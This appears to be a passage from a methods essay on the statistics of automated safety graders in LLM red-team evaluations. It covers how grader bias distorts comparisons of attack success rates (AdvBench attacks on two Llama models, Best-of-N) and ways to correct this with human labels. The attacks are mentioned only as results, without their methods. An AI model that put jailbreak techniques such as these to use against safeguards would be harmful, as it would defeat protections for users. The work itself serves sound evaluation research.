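No resampling of graded results can detect this error. The bootstrap resamples the existing grades, including the mistaken ones. A permutation test is valid for these grades, but its null hypothesis is that the grader flags both models equally often, which is false here. Adding prompts makes the test more likely to lead to a false conclusion about the models. Under a normal approximation, with independent results for the two models, a nominal 5% test reports a difference in 20% of comparisons with 40 prompts per model, 42% with 100 and 94% with 400. Checking the analysis by comparing two halves of one model's results also misses the problem, because the grader's error rates are the same for both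 halves.

If the grader catches the same share s of both models' failures and wrongly flags the same share f of their safe answers, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by s − f. Equal models then have equal reported rates on average, and the errors reduce the test's power without adding false positives. A grader with equal overall accuracy on both models can still produce different reported rates for equal models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time and the grader is 80% accurate on both, but the reported failure rates are 46% and 60%. The grader catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe answers, compared with 90% and 30% for the second.

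Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found such differences in real grades. They attacked Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct with the 520 AdvBench requests and gave the same answers to eight automated graders. One of the researchers also labelled all 1,040 answers by hand. Six graders put the models within one point of each other, but the other two disagreed about which was safer:

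| Grader | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 failures, mostly fake news and fake reviews, but only five of Llama 2's 22. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 of Llama 3's safe answers (6.9%) and 11 of Llama 2's (2.2%). Nearly all of the 34 were refusals, many of which mentioned bombs or other weapons. The gap between the models in OpenAI Moderation's false flags remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.03), but the gap in the HarmBench classifier's misses did not.

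The human labels come from one person, and Wan and colleagues don't treat them as the truth. Another annotator could disagree about, for example, whether absurd fake news is harmful. Still, the two graders can't both be right about which model is safer. The attack success rate also depended on the scoring cut-off. When one grader rated answers from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% counting scores of 3 or more, and 1.3% counting only the top score.

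False flags accumulate when a prompt counts as broken after any flagged attempt. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of safe answers and its errors are independent, a model that never fails will appear to break on 64% of prompts after 50 attempts each. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives a real example with Best-of-N, an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt. Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest when each rate was multiplied by the share of flagged answers that were really harmful. That correction removes false flags but does not account for failures that the grader missed.

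A clean result is also weaker evidence if the grader misses failures. If the grader catches only half of all harmful answers, ruling out a 1% harm rate takes 598 unflagged prompts instead of 299.

### Why agreement with humans is not enough

Researchers usually defend an automated grader by showing that it agrees with people. In the example with models A and B, the grader doubles one model's apparent failure rate relative to the other's, even though it grades 94.3% of all answers correctly. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.61, or "substantial" on a widely used scale. Both figures pool the two models' answers, so they don't show that the grader's errors fall mainly on A.

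Arawjo simulated language-model graders with various biases and amounts of noise, and ran ordinary tests on their raw scores when no true difference existed. For pass/fail grades, false positives fell as kappa rose, but the rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81. For ratings from 1 to 5, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, and the rate returned to normal only when agreement was above 0.99. The exact rates depend on the simulated biases, and with unbiased graders the rate stayed at the nominal 5%.

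A grader that agrees more closely with the true scores can produce more false positives, because random grading noise lowers agreement but also makes a gap caused by grader bias harder to detect. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and a grader adds 0.3 to every score of one model. With 100 answers from each of two equally good models, a grader whose random noise has a standard deviation of 1 correlates at 0.70 with the true scores and produces a false positive 32% of the time. Cutting the noise to 0.2 while keeping the same bias raises the correlation to 0.97 and the false positive rate to 55%.

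In another example from Arawjo, this time with real data, six language models graded 860 student essays on four topics. Their average scores had a kappa of 0.66 with human ratings on a labelled subset. A test on the models' raw scores found a difference between topics with p = 0.0002, but with trained people's ratings of all the essays, the p-value was 0.47. The models had overrated essays on one topic and underrated those on another. Arawjo picked the topics because their human scores were nearly equal, so the example shows that such an error can happen, but not how often.

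### Correcting grades with human labels

If the grader's error rates are known, the formula for the reported rate can be solved for the true one:

θ = (reported rate − f)/(s − f).

For model A this gives (14.5% − 10%)/0.90 = 5%, and for model B (6.9% − 2%)/0.98 = 5%. When failures are rare, researchers who estimate s and f from human-labelled answers have to use most of the labels to estimate f, because at a failure rate of 5%, an error of one percentage point in f changes the result 19 times as much as the same error in s. Estimating a false-flag rate of 2% to within one point takes about 750 safe answers. In an example from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide, but such an interval would be of little use for a failure rate of 5%.

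Each model needs its own estimate of the grader's error rates. If a team pooled the labels for A and B, it would estimate a false-flag rate of 6% for both. The corrected failure rates would then be 9.0% and 1.0%, and the false gap would grow from 7.6 points to 8.1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a more extreme case on biology questions. One model was truly 4.8 points more accurate than another, but raw grades put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction based on shared labels put it 33 points behind.

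*Prediction-powered inference* is a more general correction, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced for combining a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions. It works as follows for a red-team suite:

1. Run the automated grader on all the answers.
2. Choose some answers at random and have people label them.
3. Take the grader's failure rate on the unlabelled answers and multiply it by a weight λ.
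4. On the labelled answers, average the human label minus λ times the grader's label, and add this to the result.

Suppose people label 200 of model A's answers, and another 1,000 have only automated grades. The grader flags 145 of the 1,000. It also flags 29 of the 200, of which ten are harmful. With λ = 1, the estimated harmful rate is 14.5% + (10 − 29)/200 = 5%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that this estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the grader is biased. The labelled answers are enough to estimate the grader's average error, even if its cause is unknown.

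The choice of λ matters for precision. In this example, the estimate has a standard error of 2.4 points with λ = 1, which is worse than the 1.5 points from using the 200 human labels alone. The best weight is about 0.29, which gives 1.3 points. Arawjo uses this formula for the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a grader:

effective labels = L/(1 − ρ²(1 − L/N)),

where L is the number of labelled answers, N the total and ρ the correlation between the grader's labels and the human ones. For model A, ρ² is 0.31 and the 200 labels are worth 270. For model B, where the grader makes fewer errors, ρ² is 0.71 and they are worth 490. When unlabelled answers are plentiful, *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) puts the saving in labels at roughly ρ², or 31% for model A. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a grader below 0.2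 not worth using.

In Arawjo's simulations, nine corrected tests kept their false positive rates near 5% when people labelled a random sample. On the student essays, the corrected test reported a difference for 15 of 300 random selections of essays to label (5.0%). The method needs labels that weren't used to build the grader. If researchers adjust a grader's instructions after looking at the labelled answers, its errors on those answers will be smaller than its errors on others. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that reusing data this way makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

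Having few labels is a more serious limitation. Arawjo advises at least 30 per model and reports no corrected statistics below 15, partly because *Regression for the Mean* (2024) found that with very few labels the method can do worse than human labels alone. Even 30 is small when failures are rare. If the failure rates are 5%, and each model has 30 labels with 1,000 more answers graded automatically, the corrected gap between A and B has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, even with the best weights.

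Thirty labels may also contain none of the grader's mistakes. For model B this happens 56% of the time, and the correction is then calculated as if the grader were perfect, so the interval is too narrow. As one remedy, Arawjo proposes adding two invented labelled answers per model, one with a false flag and one with a missed failure. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* found that with a poor grader, prediction-powered inference got the direction of the biology comparison right but estimated the 4.8-point gap at about 14 points. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses predictions to decide what to label, also reports intervals with coverage far below nominal for rare events.

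When failures are rare, a team may be able to check every flagged answer by hand. For A and B, that means reading 214 of 2,000 answers, which would remove all the false flags. The team would still have to label a random sample of the unflagged answers to look for missed failures. Even if 299 sampled answers from A were all safe, up to 1% of its other unflagged answers could be harmful, which would add up to 0.9 percentage points to a failure rate of 5%.
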